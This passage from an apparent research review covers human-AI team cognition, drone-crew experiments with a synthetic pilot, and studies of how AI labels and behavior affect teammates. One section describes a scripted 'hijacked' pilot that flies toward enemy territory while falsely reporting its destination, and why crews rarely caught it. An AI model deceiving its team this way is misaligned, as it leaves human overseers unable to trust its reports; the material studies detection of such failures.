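If the pilot's models are similar and accurate, the pilot can predict that the photographer will want more height and start climbing early. The evidence linking shared models to performance is fairly good in human teams. The review cites a study of 71 military combat teams, which performed better when their members had similar models of both taskwork and teamwork. In 2000, Mathieu and colleagues found a similar link in simulated air combat. These are correlations, though, and team members may come to share models partly because they already work well together.

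Cooke, Gorman, Myers and Duran set out the theory of interactive team cognition in 2013. *Team Cognition as Interaction* argues that because the theory treats a team's thinking as an activity, researchers have to measure it in the team as a whole.

Suppose two crews have equally skilled members who give identical answers on a knowledge test. Shared mental model theory predicts that the crews will perform about equally well. Under interactive team cognition, their performance could differ greatly, because one crew may settle the altitude on the way to each target while the other waits until it arrives. Shared mental model theory suggests training crew members in each other's jobs, while interactive team cognition suggests having them practice exchanging information at the right time.

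The synthetic pilot's failure to anticipate its teammates' needs fits both theories, because the experiment did not vary the agent's knowledge and its communication separately.

### Counting shared links

To compare two people's mental models, researchers need a record of each. In one common method, people rate how closely related pairs of terms are, and a procedure called Pathfinder turns the ratings into a network. Pathfinder removes the link between two terms if a chain of other links connects them and every link in the chain has a higher rating than the direct one. The remaining links are the relationships the person appears to treat as most basic.

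The table gives invented ratings for four terms, from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (closely related). "Link" marks the pairs that stay connected.

| Pair | Pilot before a mission | Pilot after it | Photographer | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude and airspeed | 6, link | 6, link | 4 | 4 |
| Altitude and photograph | 2 | 6, link | 7, link | 7, link |
| Altitude and route | 5, link | 5, link | 2 | 5, link |
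| Airspeed and photograph | 1 | 1 | 6, link | 6, link |
| Airspeed and route | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Photograph and route | 3, link | 3 | 3, link | 3 |

Before the mission, the pilot's network has no link between altitude and photograph because that pair has a rating of only 2, while a chain through route connects the two terms with ratings of 5 and 3. The pilot's and photographer's networks share one link, between photograph and route. Together they contain five different links, so their similarity is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

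During the mission, the pilot learns that altitude affects the picture and raises the rating for altitude and photograph from 2 to 6. Both networks now link these two concepts. But the pilot's direct link between photograph and route has disappeared, because a stronger chain now connects them through altitude. Similarity is still 20%, even though the pilot has learned something the photographer needed the pilot to know.

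Accuracy is calculated the same way, but with an expert's network instead of a teammate's. The pilot's accuracy rises from 20% (one shared link out of five) to 50% (two out of four). Real studies use more terms, so each link changes the scores less. Similarity and accuracy can still diverge, and teammates can agree completely while all being wrong.

Neither score suits a crew of specialists very well, since the photographer doesn't need to know everything the navigator knows. Cooke proposed testing people separately on their own role and on their teammates' roles. In research published in 1998, Cooke found that team members often learned more about each other's roles over time, and that this learning was associated with better performance. Cooke helped found interactive team cognition, but this result supports the rival theory.

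All these scores depend on which questions the researcher chooses. A list that omits "effective radius" can't reveal a disagreement about it. The review also warns that questions can change the models they are meant to measure. A pilot asked to rate how closely altitude and photographs are related may think about the connection for the first time.

### What a mental model is in an agent

Researchers could examine the synthetic pilot's knowledge without a questionnaire by reading its rules and situation model. The review uses "mental model" only for lasting knowledge that can produce predictions. By that definition, the agent's rules for flying are closer to a mental model than its situation model, which mostly records temporary facts such as the current waypoint.

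A language model has no comparable list of rules to read. It could rate pairs of terms, but its ratings might not match what it does when it flies. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, address this by distinguishing people's mental models, machines' representations and the observable compatibility of their actions. By an agent's understanding of the work, they mean only that it keeps some representation of the team's situation and acts in relation to it.

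Jonker and colleagues proposed a definition of shared mental models in 2010 that covers both people and agents. Under this definition, two team members share a model to the extent that they give the same answers to questions about the task and the team. The definition works best with questions about what each member will do next, because researchers can check the answers against later behavior.

Agents also acquire their models differently from people. A person brings years of experience to a task, whereas designers may write an agent's entire understanding of it. If the agent and the photographer differ on when to settle the altitude, the cause may be how a programmer understood the task.

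A single similarity score for a human-autonomy team would therefore hide important differences between the members' mental models. The person may understand the agent well while the agent has no information about the person, and both may still understand the task in the same way.

### What people know about the agent

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) cites earlier studies in which people with more accurate views of an AI agent tended to have better team results and more satisfying interactions. This knowledge is useful when it changes what someone does, as when a navigator who knows that the synthetic pilot can misread "A" writes "altitude" in full.

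More accurate mental models of agent teammates do not always improve team performance. Schadd (2022) studied teams in which people and agents could ask each other to take over tasks. When the agents explained their requests and replies, people formed more accurate models of them, but the teams did not perform better. In a pilot study with agent-only teams, reassigning tasks had helped, provided that the agents had accurate information about each other's skills, so knowledge of teammates seems to matter for this kind of task, at least among agents. The explanations may have taught people things that did not affect their decisions, or the gain in accuracy may have been too small to affect performance.

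Having more than one agent on a team adds a further complication, because the agents' own models may conflict. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) examined the effect of people's models of their AI teammates when the team's two agents had compatible or incompatible models. Even a person who understood each agent perfectly could still have to resolve a conflict between them.

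### What the agent infers about people

*A Framework for Developing and Using Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Teams* (Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams, 2017) proposed giving robots explicit records of goals, roles, abilities and beliefs, including those of human teammates. According to the 2022 review, the framework has no way to compare the robot's record with what the person believes. Gervits and colleagues later implemented the framework in several robots working with a person in a virtual task, and reported benefits. But the robots shared the model with each other, and the researchers did not measure the person's model.

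DARPA's ASIST program (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams) supported research on agents that infer what people on a team believe and intend. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) suggests that such agents may have something closer to a theory of behavior than a full theory of mind. An agent with a theory of behavior can learn that a photographer who leaves the camera alone usually needs a reminder. If it also had a theory of mind, it could infer that the photographer still has the old target in mind and use that to decide what the reminder should say. The difference would matter most in situations the agent had not encountered before.

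*Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (2023) describes an agent designed to make the second kind of inference. The agent keeps a separate model of each person's beliefs and another of what the team has in common. It updates these models during the task so it can step in as soon as it detects a mismatch.

An invented case shows how the inference can work. The navigator changes the next target while the photographer is busy, and the agent puts the chance that the photographer has taken in the change at 80%. A photographer who knows about the change resets the camera within 20 seconds nine times out of ten. One who doesn't know happens to reset it in that time two times out of ten. Twenty seconds pass and the camera hasn't moved. The chance that the photographer knows is now:

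(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 33%

The agent then has to decide whether to send a reminder. Suppose that a reminder takes up ten seconds inside the target area, where the crew loses one point a second, and always corrects a mistake that would lose them the 200 points for a missed photograph. The reminder is worth sending whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5%. An agent that followed this rule would send many needless reminders, and the photographer might stop reading them. Luther (2026) reports that the content and timing of interventions were recurring problems when proactive agents joined small teams on time-sensitive tasks.

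### Measuring agreement in mixed teams

In *Let's Think Together!*, Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues (2022) assessed shared mental models, performance and trust in human-agent teams. They compared teams of three people with teams of two people and one agent and teams of one person and two agents. When a team has only one person, researchers have no second set of human ratings to compare with that person's. They can instead compare the person's network with the agents' representations or with an expert's network, or ask how much the person thinks the team agrees. A team could do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

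*I See You* reports an experiment that varied how much spatial information players had in NeoCITIES, the emergency-response game, with the same three kinds of team. Teams with agents outperformed the all-human teams, and those with two agents did best. With more spatial information, mental-model similarity tended to rise in the teams with agents and fall in the all-human teams. The overall interaction was significant, but the follow-up comparisons were inconclusive. In their written answers, players indicated that spatial information helped them understand the agent and form more accurate models.

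The performance ranking is weak evidence that shared mental models helped, because agents can be very skilled at this game. In the earlier experiment by McNeese and colleagues, mixed teams outscored all-human teams even though members of the mixed teams rated their teamwork lower.

The 2022 review found no quantitative evidence linking any version of a human-AI shared mental model to better team performance. Hanna and Richards had reported in 2018 that shared understanding, communication and trust were all positively correlated with performance in teams of people and virtual agents. But they measured shared understanding by asking people to rate it. Someone who enjoyed working with the agent might rate both trust and understanding highly, even if that person and the agent disagreed about the task.

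### Finding mismatches in conversation

Questionnaires either interrupt the work or come after it. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, looked for mismatches in what people said as they worked. Twenty pairs played a video game in which both players stood on the same tower. The spotter had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far. The photographer had powerful binoculars but relied on the spotter's descriptions. Each pair played four eight-minute levels.

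A language model used the transcripts to track each player's beliefs and classify mismatches into four types:

- Contradiction: one player believes something and the other believes the opposite.
- Omission: one player's model lacks something that the other believes.
- False belief: a player believes something that the known facts contradict.
- Unsupported belief: neither the known facts nor the other player's model confirms or contradicts what a player believes.

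The software found 1,447 mismatches, or about one every 27 seconds of play, with totals ranging from 44 to 176 per pair. Most mismatches were omissions, while false and unsupported beliefs were rare. Many pairs had fewer contradictions by the last level, but omissions changed less with experience.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz then used each pair's average over the first three levels to predict its total in the fourth. The correlation between predicted and actual totals was 0.56. They point out that this could just mean that some pairs consistently have more mismatches than others. Some pairs may also talk more, which would give the software more statements to compare.

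The evidence for a link to performance is much weaker. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz compared the target scores of only two pairs, which scored 8 and 5 out of 19. The higher-scoring pair had fewer mismatches, but with two pairs this would happen half the time by chance.

Counting every omission as a mismatch also favors shared mental model theory. The photographer doesn't need the spotter's whole briefing, only enough to recognize the target. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz try to count only omissions of what a person's role implies they should know, and they accept that omissions may be tolerable when people can share knowledge on demand. According to interactive team cognition theory, it matters most that the information arrives before someone needs it. Software could check this by recording when each omission ends and whether the photographer had already acted without the information.

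### When the work changes

A shared model has little time to go out of date in a 40-minute mission. Lindley and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, studied months-long work in which people and agents rely on shared files. Suppose a team drops a hypothesis during a meeting but leaves it in the project plan. Everyone has access to the plan, but only the people know that the hypothesis no longer matters, so an agent that reads the plan will continue to analyze data to test it.

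Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which a team builds a shared understanding, acts on it, drifts from it and has to rebuild it. They propose that systems look for moments when drift would have serious consequences, instead of constantly asking people to confirm everything. The proposal is sensible, but the evidence is preliminary. It comes from a scientific team, a machine-learning team and the researchers' own work with agents. The study of the scientific team focused on four people between March and June 2026. Lindley and colleagues describe the cases as illustrative and have not yet tested the framework on new work.

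Giving the agent more files may not solve the problem. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which background files raised the cost of running agents but generally didn't make them more successful. They also cite a 2024 comparison in which language models did less than people to establish common ground, apparently because the models treated it as already established. Newer models may check more often. The 2022 review reports that shared mental models in human teams developed more when members argued over differences and resolved them. An agent that rarely questions its instructions could let a misunderstanding persist for a long time.

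In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask whether the theory of team situation awareness still works for agents that choose and revise their own plans. The drone researchers measure team situation awareness by scoring whether a crew overcomes a roadblock, whereas Lou and colleagues say team members have shared awareness when they notice compatible things, interpret them compatibly and expect compatible futures. Shared mental models make this possible, and members normally correct their differences by comparing what they expected with what happened.

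According to Lou and colleagues, agents with open-ended goals create three kinds of uncertainty. People may not know what the agent will do next, whether its fluent explanations are well founded, or whether its goals and abilities will stay the same. Team situation awareness theory remains useful for specifying what people and agents need to agree on, but Lou and colleagues doubt that repeated updates will always bring them closer to agreement. For example, a person and an agent may agree about the aircraft's position and the next target while the agent is about to change the route in a way the person doesn't expect.

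They propose measuring how closely a person's and an agent's expectations of the future match, and how similarly the two weigh competing goals. Their article is a commentary without new data and deals mainly with one person and one agent. The concern is strongest for agents that change between sessions. A software update could make a navigator's accurate model of such a pilot wrong, whereas the synthetic pilot's rules were fixed, so what people learned about them stayed true. The theory needs much less revision for an agent with one stable goal and a fixed set of actions.

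Interactive team cognition is better suited to a changing teammate in one respect, because researchers who use it measure what the team is doing now. But an agent can exchange well-timed messages while working toward the wrong goal, and detecting this requires comparing the agent's goal with its human teammates' goal.

### Separating the two theories

Much of the evidence fits both theories. The National Academies describe similar and accurate models as contributing to good team processes, which then improve performance, so knowledge would have its effect largely through interaction. Communication also helps people build shared models. From the interactive side, *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* counts an exchange as evidence of team thinking only if it carries information relevant to the task and another member takes it up in a way that changes the team's understanding, plans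 or coordination. Frequent communication alone is not enough. Researchers would need to know something about people's understanding to apply that standard.

The theories disagree about whether shared knowledge explains anything that interaction doesn't, and whether tests of individuals can measure what matters. The drone laboratory's voice-and-chat experiment had too few crews to settle either question.

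Researchers could run a better test with an agent, because they can control its knowledge and its messages separately. They could build four versions of the synthetic pilot with the same flying and language skills. Two would have rules for predicting the altitude the photographer needs, and two would not. Within each pair, one version would ask scripted questions before every target, and the other would ask only when it lacked information for its own job.

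If shared mental model theory is right, the version of the agent that can predict the altitude should help the crew even without the scripted questions, because it can climb early on its own. If interactive team cognition is right, most of the benefit should come from the questions, even when the agent has no rules about the photographer's needs. Researchers could also test the human members' mental models before and after the missions. If the team's scores improved but the models didn't become more similar or accurate, that would favor interactive team cognition.

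The experimenters should then block messages between the pilot and photographer for a few targets. The crew would have to rely on what its members already knew. If crews with better shared knowledge still performed better, their advantage would be hard to attribute to the messages they were exchanging at the time.

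## How people treat a teammate they believe is a machine

The people who flew with the synthetic pilot knew it was software because their instructions explained how to write messages it could understand. The synthetic crews therefore differed from the novice crews both in how the pilot behaved and in what its teammates believed about it. If a photographer stopped volunteering information to the pilot, the reason might be that the pilot had used it poorly, or that the photographer doubted from the start that software would use it at all. A better agent would make better use of the information but would not necessarily remove that doubt.

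Researchers can separate the effect of believing a teammate is a machine from the effect of how the teammate behaves. They can tell people that a human teammate is a machine, give the same machine different labels, or put a machine on a team without telling anyone it is one.

### Human pilots presented as software

Cooke's group tried the first approach while the synthetic pilot was still in development. Each of the 20 crews had three ordinary participants, so every pilot was a human beginner. The experimenters told the navigator and photographer in ten crews that their pilot was synthetic, and told those in the ten control crews that the pilot was a person in another location. All the crews communicated by chat and flew five missions. The pilots presented as synthetic did not know they were standing in for a machine, which is unusual in a Wizard of Oz study.

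Believing that a teammate was a machine made almost no difference to mission scores, which averaged 256 in the misled crews and 259 in the control crews (p = 0.94). Cooke and colleagues also found no significant difference in the number of messages, process ratings, or the similarity and accuracy of members' task knowledge.

Navigators and photographers in the misled crews agreed more strongly that the pilot was a good team member (p = 0.003) and that they would want the same pilot again (p = 0.002). (The answer scale in the published report has "strongly agree" at both ends, presumably a misprint.) By the last mission, the misled crews also reported less workload. Cooke and colleagues suggest that people were impressed with the automation. If so, the advantage depended on low expectations of software, since the ordinary English of a beginner pilot would have seemed remarkable coming from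 a program. An agent that misunderstood messages would not have had this advantage.

The misled crews made 696 suggestions to teammates, 36% more than the control crews' 511. Navigators and photographers made nearly all of them in both groups. Cooke and colleagues take the difference as a sign that people want more control over a machine than over a person, but the evidence is weak. The overall difference was not significant (p = 0.45), and the change in the gap across missions was significant only at a looser threshold of 0.10. The totals also include suggestions that the navigator and photographer made to each other rather than to the pilot.

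Crews that made more suggestions did worse at targets. Crewmates may give a struggling pilot more advice whether they believe the pilot is a person or a machine, so a few weak pilots among the ten in the misled crews could account for the whole difference in suggestions.

### Did the crews believe it?

At the end, the experimenters asked the misled navigators and photographers whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was a human participant, and 90 percent said yes. Cooke and colleagues consider the question leading, since asking it practically reveals that there was a trick. A yes could also mean anything from a passing doubt in the fifth mission to certainty from the first. Still, the pilots were people writing freely, and their messages would have contained plenty of clues.

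If many participants saw through the story, the two groups were more alike than the researchers intended. The equal mission scores would then be weak evidence about crews that are convinced their pilot is a machine. Differences that appeared despite the suspicion are harder to dismiss, and the difference in liking is the best supported. The analysis treated the two people who rated each pilot as separate data points, but even if both had always given identical ratings, counting each crew once would leave a p value of about 0.03.

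The groups may have differed in more than belief. According to *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, all three members of each control crew signed their consent forms together and saw one another, while the misled navigators and photographers never saw their pilot. Some apparent effects of believing the pilot was a machine could therefore come from never having met the pilot. The control crews sent more positive messages in the first two missions, which is consistent with meeting having made them friendlier at the start, but the misled crews sent more in the last two.

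Later analyses of the same 20 crews were less favorable to the misled ones. *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, by Demir, McNeese and Cooke, examined how the crews' behavior changed over time. According to the 2019 review, the control crews planned more and processed targets more efficiently, and the misled crews communicated more predictably. Predictability was also more negatively related to efficiency at targets in the misled crews than in the control crews. The review concludes that merely believing the pilot was not human made planning harder.

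That conclusion is too strong for the data. The original report included planning among its eight types of message and found no significant difference. The review illustrates predictability with one crew of each kind, whose determinism was 77.6% and 46%, but the original analysis of all 20 crews found no significant difference there either (p = 0.23). The newer method may have detected a real difference that the older one missed, or a pattern that would not appear in another 20 crews, and nobody seems to have checked with new ones.

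The experiment is more useful for interpreting the results of crews that flew with the real agent. Across the misled and control crews together, questions about teammates' status fell from 12.5 in the first mission to 8.3 in the fifth, while status updates rose. The fall in questions was significant only at the 0.10 level, but questions fell similarly in the later novice crews and did not fall in the crews with the real agent. Believing that the pilot was software did not noticeably stop the misled crews from developing, so the crews with the real agent more likely failed to develop because of the agent's behavior or the templates people had to use with it.

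### What people say about supposed machines

Musick, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) used a similar deception in *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* but relied on interviews. They had 46 all-human teams complete a teamwork simulation and led participants in two of the conditions to believe that one or more teammates were autonomous agents. They built their categories from what the teams said about the experience afterward instead of starting with fixed hypotheses.

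*What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* reports that the themes in participants' interviews differed according to how many people and agents they thought were on the team. The interviews covered feelings toward teammates, how the team worked and how its members came to think as a team. Every supposed agent was actually a person, so bad software can't explain the differences.

Interviews show how people explain their teamwork, which is not always how they behaved. Someone may blame an unanswered message on the program's limits if they think their teammate is software, or assume the teammate was busy if they think it is a person. In both cases, they may have sent the same number of messages and finished with the same score. The study is therefore better evidence that belief changes people's explanations than that it changes a team's results.

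### Rank, trust and blame

A label can also give a machine a higher or lower rank than the person working with it. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, Gall and Stanton (2024) had 31 people play a simple air traffic game in which an agent recommended routes around a danger zone. Each player had a rank of two stars. The agent's picture showed one, two or three stars and looked like either a person or a machine. Every version of the agent made errors at the same rates, which separated the effect of appearance from people's responses to the agent's mistakes.

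Gall and Stanton treated accepting a recommendation as trust, and rejecting it, ignoring it or taking manual control as a lack of trust. The odds of players accepting a recommendation were about 1.5 times as high for the lowest-ranked humanlike agent as for the highest-ranked one. Gall and Stanton had expected the opposite, since soldiers might trust a superior more. Players also blamed the highest-ranked humanlike agent more when things went wrong, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale and by 0.92 on hard missions. Blame did not differ significantly between the high- and low-ranking machinelike agents.

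However, the stars may not have worked as intended. After each mission, players rated the agent from 1 (a follower) to 7 (a leader), and all six versions averaged between 3.75 and 3.95. Gall and Stanton therefore advise caution about every result involving rank. At least one player noticed the stars, explaining their blame by saying they had "expected more from 3-star agents", but players could notice the stars without feeling that they were working for a superior.

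Another problem with the trust result is that the analysis includes 3,231 decisions for the highest rank and only 2,235 for the lowest, even though each rank appeared in the same number of missions. If players had accepted the same number of recommendations from both, this imbalance alone would make the odds of acceptance about 1.6 times as high for the lowest rank. The published totals don't show whether players overrode the highest-ranked agents more often or the game happened to offer more recommendations in those missions.

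### Calling a language model a teammate

Language models make the effects of labels easier to study, because the same model can plausibly be called either a tool or a teammate. Flathmann, McNeese and Sengupta had 778 people work online with a commercial language model, in real time, on a task where each side depended on the other. They presented the model to some participants as a tool and to others as a teammate. People who thought of it as a teammate trusted it more and wrote to it more positively.

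The software was the same, so the label caused these differences. But more trust and friendlier wording do not necessarily mean better results. The experiment was large enough to reliably detect a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation between two equal groups, so even small differences could be statistically significant. Participants' earlier experience with AI still predicted what they thought of the model, so the label did not override the influence of that experience. More trust is useful only if the model deserves it, which is one reason people disagree about whether designers should use the word "teammate".

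An earlier study, Walliser and Shaw's *The Perception of Teamwork With an Autonomous Agent* (2017), reported that the idea of teamwork improved both people's feelings and their performance. Someone who works with a program as a teammate might check on it, share more with it or adjust their own plans, but changing one word on an instruction screen may not be enough to prompt any of this.

*What's in a Name?* (*Human Factors*, June 2026) examines whether calling AI a "teammate", "support" or a "tool" affects people's acceptance of it by changing how much agency and conscious experience they attribute to it. Agency is roughly the capacity to plan and act, and conscious experience is the capacity to feel. The two could have opposite effects on acceptance. For example, a navigator might welcome an AI pilot that seems able to plan but be uneasy about one that seems able to suffer.

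People also judge whether an agent is a teammate by what it does. In *Is it me or is it us*, a preregistered experiment, 94 people each worked with agents that had no, partial or high autonomy. When the agent was partly autonomous rather than not autonomous at all, people felt more strongly that their tasks and the agent's depended on each other and that each had a distinct role. They also identified more with the team and were more inclined to see the agent as a member of it. Designers who want people to treat software as a teammate can therefore change its behavior as well as its name.

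### Machines that nobody announced

Researchers can remove the label by not telling people that a machine is present. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) did this with 905 people in online groups of three. Each group had ten minutes to discuss a survival problem, an ethical dilemma or a piece of creative writing. Some groups were all human, while others included one or two language-model agents. People and agents all appeared under neutral names such as Kevin or Stuart.

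Yan and colleagues made the agents either supportive or contrarian. Contrarian agents lowered psychological safety (people's sense that they could speak up without being punished) and the quality of the discussion. Two raters judged discussion quality without knowing which groups included agents. Supportive agents improved the discussion but did not affect psychological safety. Participants were poor at identifying the agents, and the effects remained after Yan and colleagues accounted for differences in that ability.

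These effects came from how the agents behaved, since they occurred even when people did not know that a machine was present. A contrarian person might have had the same effect, but no people in the experiment were instructed to behave that way. The change in atmosphere also had little visible effect on individual results. When participants repeated the task alone afterward, their average improvement was close to zero in every kind of group.

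For a drone crew, this means that changing an agent's label would not make up for an off-putting manner. It also means that a comparison of human and AI teammates can easily become a comparison of two conversational styles.

### How people treat each other

An AI member may also affect how its human teammates treat each other. In July 2026, Nia Nixon's research group at the University of California, Irvine, published an experiment on this, *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, which compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. Each team discussed a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue by text chat for 18 minutes. The AI ran on a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and had a fixed personality.

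Graffius (2026) summarizes the results in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*. The AI talked the most but contributed the least new information. Students on its teams responded to each other less than students in the all-human trios did, and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. These differences appeared almost immediately. Students felt less valued the more the AI dominated a conversation.

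That last result suggests that the agent's behavior mattered more than its label. All 16 teams had the same AI, so the presence of a machine can't explain why students felt less valued on some teams than on others. It is still uncertain whether the AI's dominance caused the difference, because quiet students leave more room for an AI to dominate and may have felt less valued anyway.

The comparison with all-human teams is harder to interpret because, as the teamwork consultant Graffius points out, the AI teams had only two people while the others had three. If students divide their replies equally between their two teammates, every reply in an all-human team goes to a person, but only half do in a team with an AI. The researchers used per-student measures to reduce this problem, but a student with one human partner still has fewer people to respond to and feel included by. A third group,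 in which pairs of students worked without an AI, would have shown how much of the difference came from having one person fewer.

The agent was also especially talkative, and other experiments suggest that this is common. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (2025) describes a GPT-4 teammate that guided the planning and drove decisions but remained socially detached. The AI pilot in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* was talkative too. An agent that speaks less might let people contribute more, though the drone experiments show that a pilot can also be too quiet.

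Teams can sometimes benefit when people talk less to each other. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) reports on ethics discussions among several people and several AI agents. Participants talked less to each other, and although they valued human responses more, they found it easier to talk to the AI and felt less pressure. Some said that debating with an agent helped them express their opinions more honestly, and that they could stop to think because the discussion continued without them. On a drone crew, such pauses would be risky if the silent member were the only one who knew the altitude limits.

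All these experiments involved brief contact, and first impressions of a machine may not last. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 student teams that had a weekly chat of about ten minutes with an AI agent. Nine teams had an agent that challenged quick agreement, and eight had one that encouraged quiet members to contribute. The platform limited the agent to roughly 30% of the turns.

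Students expressed less agreement and used less social language and fewer exclamation marks when writing to the agent than when writing to each other. This could be because the agent was a machine or because of the kind of messages it sent. Students rated the agent as more helpful in sessions when it wrote more. Their trust in AI before the course predicted neither these ratings nor how they changed, though with only 48 students, a modest effect could have gone undetected. An agent that writes more may seem more helpful even while it leaves people feeling less valued.

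Students always rated the encouraging agent as less helpful than the challenging one, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Yet the teams that worked with it began with lower ratings of their collaboration and ended with higher ones (p = 0.015). Nixon and colleagues can't tell whether the encouragement eventually worked. Teams that rated their agent as less helpful tended to improve more (r = 0.64), so the students may have grown closer partly by putting up with the agent together.

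## Crews under equipment failure, agent failure and attack

In the third experiment on human-autonomy teams, Cooke's group caused failures deliberately, whereas the synthetic pilot's breakdowns in earlier missions with people had been unplanned. A trained experimenter played the pilot in this Wizard of Oz study, following a script that imitated the agent's limited English. Experimenters removed information from displays, had the pilot misunderstand messages and, once per crew, had the pilot fly toward enemy territory while claiming to be going elsewhere.

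Twenty-two pairs of students served as navigator and photographer, although *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* reports 20 crews. Each crew flew ten 40-minute missions, four in the first session and six in the second, one or two weeks later.

### Nineteen failures in ten missions

The first mission had no failures. Each of the other nine had one equipment failure (which the researchers call an "automation" failure) and one agent failure (an "autonomy" failure). The tenth also had the attack. Crews had about 400 seconds to overcome an equipment or agent failure and take a good photograph.

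| Failure | What happened | What the crew had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The pilot's or photographer's screen lost flight information | Send the missing information from another screen |
| Agent | The pilot misunderstood a message, or left a target before the photographer had a picture | Keep sending the correct information, or tell the pilot to go back |
| Attack | The pilot flew toward an enemy waypoint and denied it | Alert "intelligence", an experimenter on the chat system |

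For example, the photographer's screen might stop showing the distance to a target called H-area. The navigator could then type, "The current distance from H-AREA is 4.5." The participant guides that Lematta reproduces include this message, as well as "Go back to H-area" for a pilot that leaves too early. They have no sample message for an aircraft heading into enemy territory, but during training the experimenters showed the navigator the forbidden waypoint and explained whom to alert.

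The scripted pilot never confirmed that it had understood a message. If it set the wrong altitude, its teammates had to notice this on their own screens.

### How often crews recovered

*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, by McNeese, Demir and colleagues, reports that crews overcame 65% of equipment failures and 64% of agent failures. Only nine of the 22 crews (41%) overcame the attack. Each crew faced it just once, so the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 61%.

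Crews overcame equipment and agent failures at nearly equal rates overall, but the 2019 review reports that they overcame more equipment failures and fewer agent failures as the missions went on. They must therefore have started out better at handling agent failures than equipment failures and ended up worse. Mission scores, target scores and process ratings all rose, so this was not part of a general decline. Crews also pushed more information and pulled less.

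People may have lost patience with the pilot, or the later agent failures may simply have been harder. In Lematta's schedule, the pilot completely misunderstood a message in one of the three agent failures in the first session and one of the six in the second. It left a target too early in one of the three in the first session and three of the six in the second. Teammates have little time to react when the pilot leaves early.

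The equipment failures may have become easier. The share of failures in which the pilot lost only the altitude and airspeed readings rose from a third to a half, and both teammates could read those two values on their own screens. Varying the order of failures across crews would have separated the effect of experience from that of the schedule.

A later experiment suggests that crews had learned to handle only a few familiar equipment failures. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) gave 30 crews a series of different equipment failures. Success fell between the second and fourth missions as the failures became more complex (p = 0.002). In the fourth mission, for instance, the photographer could no longer send messages directly to the pilot and had to go through the navigator.

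Even when success rates are equal, crews may also differ in how smoothly they recover. *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* used message times to estimate how long crews took to devise and carry out a new procedure. Crews were more resilient and progressed toward targets more successfully during equipment failures than during agent failures.

### Why false reports are hard to catch

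A photographer whose screen goes blank knows immediately that something is wrong and what information is missing. When the synthetic pilot misunderstands a message, the evidence may be a repeated question or a wrong altitude. But a hijacked pilot gives the answer its teammates expect, so to detect the hijacking they have to doubt an ordinary message and check it against something the pilot doesn't control.

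The navigator could do this by comparing the aircraft's heading with the map. Suppose the target lies to the east and the pilot says the aircraft is on its way there, but it is flying south. The heading doesn't match the pilot's report, but an aircraft might also fly south for a minute to go around a hazard. While planning the next part of the route, the navigator has to keep watching or ask the photographer, whose job doesn't normally include checking the pilot's course.

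The crews had also learned the wrong response to an attack from the earlier agent failures. In those failures, the pilot made mistakes that its teammates could correct by resending information or giving another instruction. A hijacked pilot would only answer a resent target name with another false assurance, so the crew had to stop trying to correct it and alert someone outside the crew.

The 41% therefore measures whether crews both noticed the problem and reported it. Some may have noticed the wrong course but kept arguing with the pilot, and others may have forgotten an instruction they had heard a week or two earlier. The attack also came near the end of the last mission, which had two other failures and, according to the 2019 review, a higher workload than the earlier missions.

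The false reports are a likely reason for the low success rate, but the experiment can't separate their effect from the other possible causes. It would have helped if some crews had faced a pilot that flew to the same forbidden waypoint by mistake and truthfully gave its destination when asked.

### What successful crews did

The 2019 review compares two crews in the final mission. In the successful crew, all three members sent more messages during each failure, and the crew overcame every failure. The other crew also communicated more during the equipment failure and recovered from it. But its navigator sent nothing during the agent failure, and its photographer apparently didn't notice the attack or didn't realize what the others needed to know.

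Demir and colleagues describe recovery from equipment failures as an exchange among all three crew members, whereas agent failures required both people to keep correcting the synthetic pilot, even when the problem seemed to be the pilot's. Researchers who later studied communication in such crews concluded that the best crews matched their approach more closely to the complexity of the failure.

Lematta tested whether better crews experimented more by counting messages whose content, sender or recipient was new to the crew, excluding routine messages about targets. High-performing crews averaged 46 new messages per mission, middle-performing crews 22 and low-performing crews 36. The differences were significant only at a looser threshold of 0.10 (p = 0.053).

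The low-performing crews sent more new kinds of messages than the middle-performing ones, which suggests that such messages were not enough to improve performance. Lematta suggests that the low-performing crews' messages may have been irrelevant or badly timed. A crew in trouble also has more reason to improvise, so poor performance may have caused some of the new messages.

The average number of new messages fell from 43 in the first mission to 26 in the eighth, then rose to 45 in the tenth. The attack probably prompted some of this increase, since it was the only kind of failure the crews had not yet faced. But the first mission had almost as many new messages without any failures, because nearly everything was new to the crews then.

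### Trust after repeated failures

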